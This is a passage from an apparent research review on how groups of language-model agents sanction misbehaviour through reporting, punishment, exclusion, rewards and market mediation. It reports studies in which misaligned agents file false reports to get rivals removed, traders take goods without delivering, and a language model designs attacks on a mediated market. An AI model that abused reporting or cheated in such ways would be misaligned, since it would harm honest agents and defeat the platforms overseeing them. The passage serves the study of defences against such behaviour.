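| Check, and remove authors of rejected reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
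| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The method with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of misaligned agent, and never scored below 1.77. According to Ye and Steinhardt, it removed about half as many good agents as the original method did while removing the same share of bad ones. Removing agents whose reports were rejected worked best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but it did worse than chance in the chatbot simulation with fine-tuned agents. Removing agents for rejected reports would also give a cautious agent a good reason not to report anything.

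#### Whether agents will report at all

No scoring method helps if nobody files a report. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that reports in their simulations were voluntary and sparse, so many violations may have gone unreported. In early trials of the chatbot simulation, agents focused on writing good answers and rarely thought about reporting, even when an opponent's answer was obviously harmful. The researchers then added a reminder to consider whether the opponent had broken a rule. The general instructions also told every agent that it was responsible for reporting violations.

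This is a milder form of second-order free riding, because the whole group benefits when an offender is removed and each agent can leave the reporting to the others. But a report takes only a sentence or two, whereas a punisher in the four-player game gives up 5 tokens, so a much weaker motive should be enough to report. Here that motive seems to have come from an instruction. The good agents reported offenders without being trained or prompted to be hostile, while the misaligned agents filed far more of the false reports in the advertising and chatbot simulations. On this evidence, reporting does not require a wish to harm, and training against spite might make reports more accurate.

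The evidence doesn't separate duty from self-interest, because the agents were competing and an honest reporter also gained from losing a rival. The reporter was also fairly safe, since agents were never told who had reported them. Agents have less protection in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). An agent cheated by another trader can warn the whole market, but the warning carries its name and the cheat may retaliate. An agent that cares only about its own earnings might prefer to stay silent.

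Training against spite could also unintentionally stop an agent from reporting rule-breakers. A report can get an agent removed from a platform, which is a serious harm, so a developer who penalises every act that makes another agent worse off will also penalise accurate reports. Penalising only harm to agents that obeyed the rules avoids this. Nobody appears to have measured how either kind of training changes an agent's willingness to report.

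Ye and Steinhardt suggest two ways to get more reports. A platform could require each agent to review another occasionally as a condition of staying, or it could pay a small bonus for reports that prove accurate. Compulsory review suits a gentle agent particularly well, because the agent only has to answer truthfully when asked.

A fixed instruction can also replace the motive to punish, but it can become harmful when circumstances change. In *Internal vs. External*, the search program's rules for a public goods game required every agent to contribute all 10 of its tokens and to spend one token punishing someone who gave less. With six players, a free rider gains 7.5 tokens and loses 3 for each token spent on punishment, so three obedient agents are enough to deter free riding. Groups with these rules did better than groups that wrote their own, though the requirement to contribute everything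 may explain most of the difference. When the researchers changed the game so that contributing destroyed value, the rules still required full contributions, and these groups went from performing best to performing worst.

### Exclusion, rewards and refusal to deal

Excluding a free rider can benefit contributors immediately. When three players in the four-player game contribute, the pot holds 96 tokens. Each player gets 24 if all four share it, but each contributor gets 32 if they exclude the free rider. A contributor gains if excluding him costs her less than 8 tokens. The free rider keeps his own 20, which is 12 less than he would have earned by contributing.

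Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, find that keeping the free riders' share helps excluders succeed even when excluders are rare. A lone contributor among three free riders turns her 20 tokens into 32 and can keep them all if she excludes the others. If excluding costs her less than 4 tokens per free rider, she ends up with more than the 20 tokens that players earn when nobody contributes. Contributors who leave the excluding to others do better than excluders in the same group, but they lose out in groups without an excluder. As long as a few free riders keep appearing, excluders can earn more on average than these contributors.

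An agent that cared only about its own earnings would exclude free riders under these conditions, so a gentle agent can do it without hostility. But exclusion has to be reliable. If it fails half the time, a free rider in the four-player game earns 32 tokens on average, the same as a contributor. Sasaki and Uchida add that identifying free riders must be cheap. If excluders have to pay for monitoring even when everyone contributes, contributors who don't monitor will replace them. Exclusion is impossible when the benefit reaches everyone regardless, as clean air does. A banned agent's owner may also be able to start another copy under a new name.

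Rewards work without excluding or harming anyone, but somebody has to keep paying them while everyone cooperates. A group of four full contributors has to hand out 48 tokens every round to cancel the 12-token advantage of free riding. Members can also free ride on a reward fund, and if the money comes from outside, cooperation may end when the funding stops.

Refusing to deal with a cheat is easiest in a market, where a trader can go elsewhere. Ng and Shen report that in earlier work by Fu and colleagues, the cooperation rate in public goods games rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when language model agents had reputations and could cut their links to defectors. An agent with only one possible supplier cannot go elsewhere, and refusing to cooperate with a cheat in a public goods game would hurt the other contributors too.

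A platform can sometimes make cheating impossible, so there is nothing to punish. Ng and Shen simulated a market in which 18 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A trader could accept a deal and take the goods without delivering its own. The researchers compared eight sets of rules, including reputation scores, binding contracts, complaints and fines that agents paid to impose, while gradually adding hostile traders. Mediation worked best. It lets agents hand a trade to a neutral program that either carries out both sides or cancels the trade. Ng and Shen then used a language model to design attacks on the mediated market, and the most effective attack reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3 percent without destroying the market.

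Mediation works because the program can inspect the goods and hold them until both sides deliver. It cannot inspect or hold effort, such as the care an agent took in checking its part of a shared report. If the other agents also can't replace a careless member or withhold the finished report from it, a fine may be the only effective sanction, and they still have to pay to have the fine imposed and tell the enforcer what the careless agent did.
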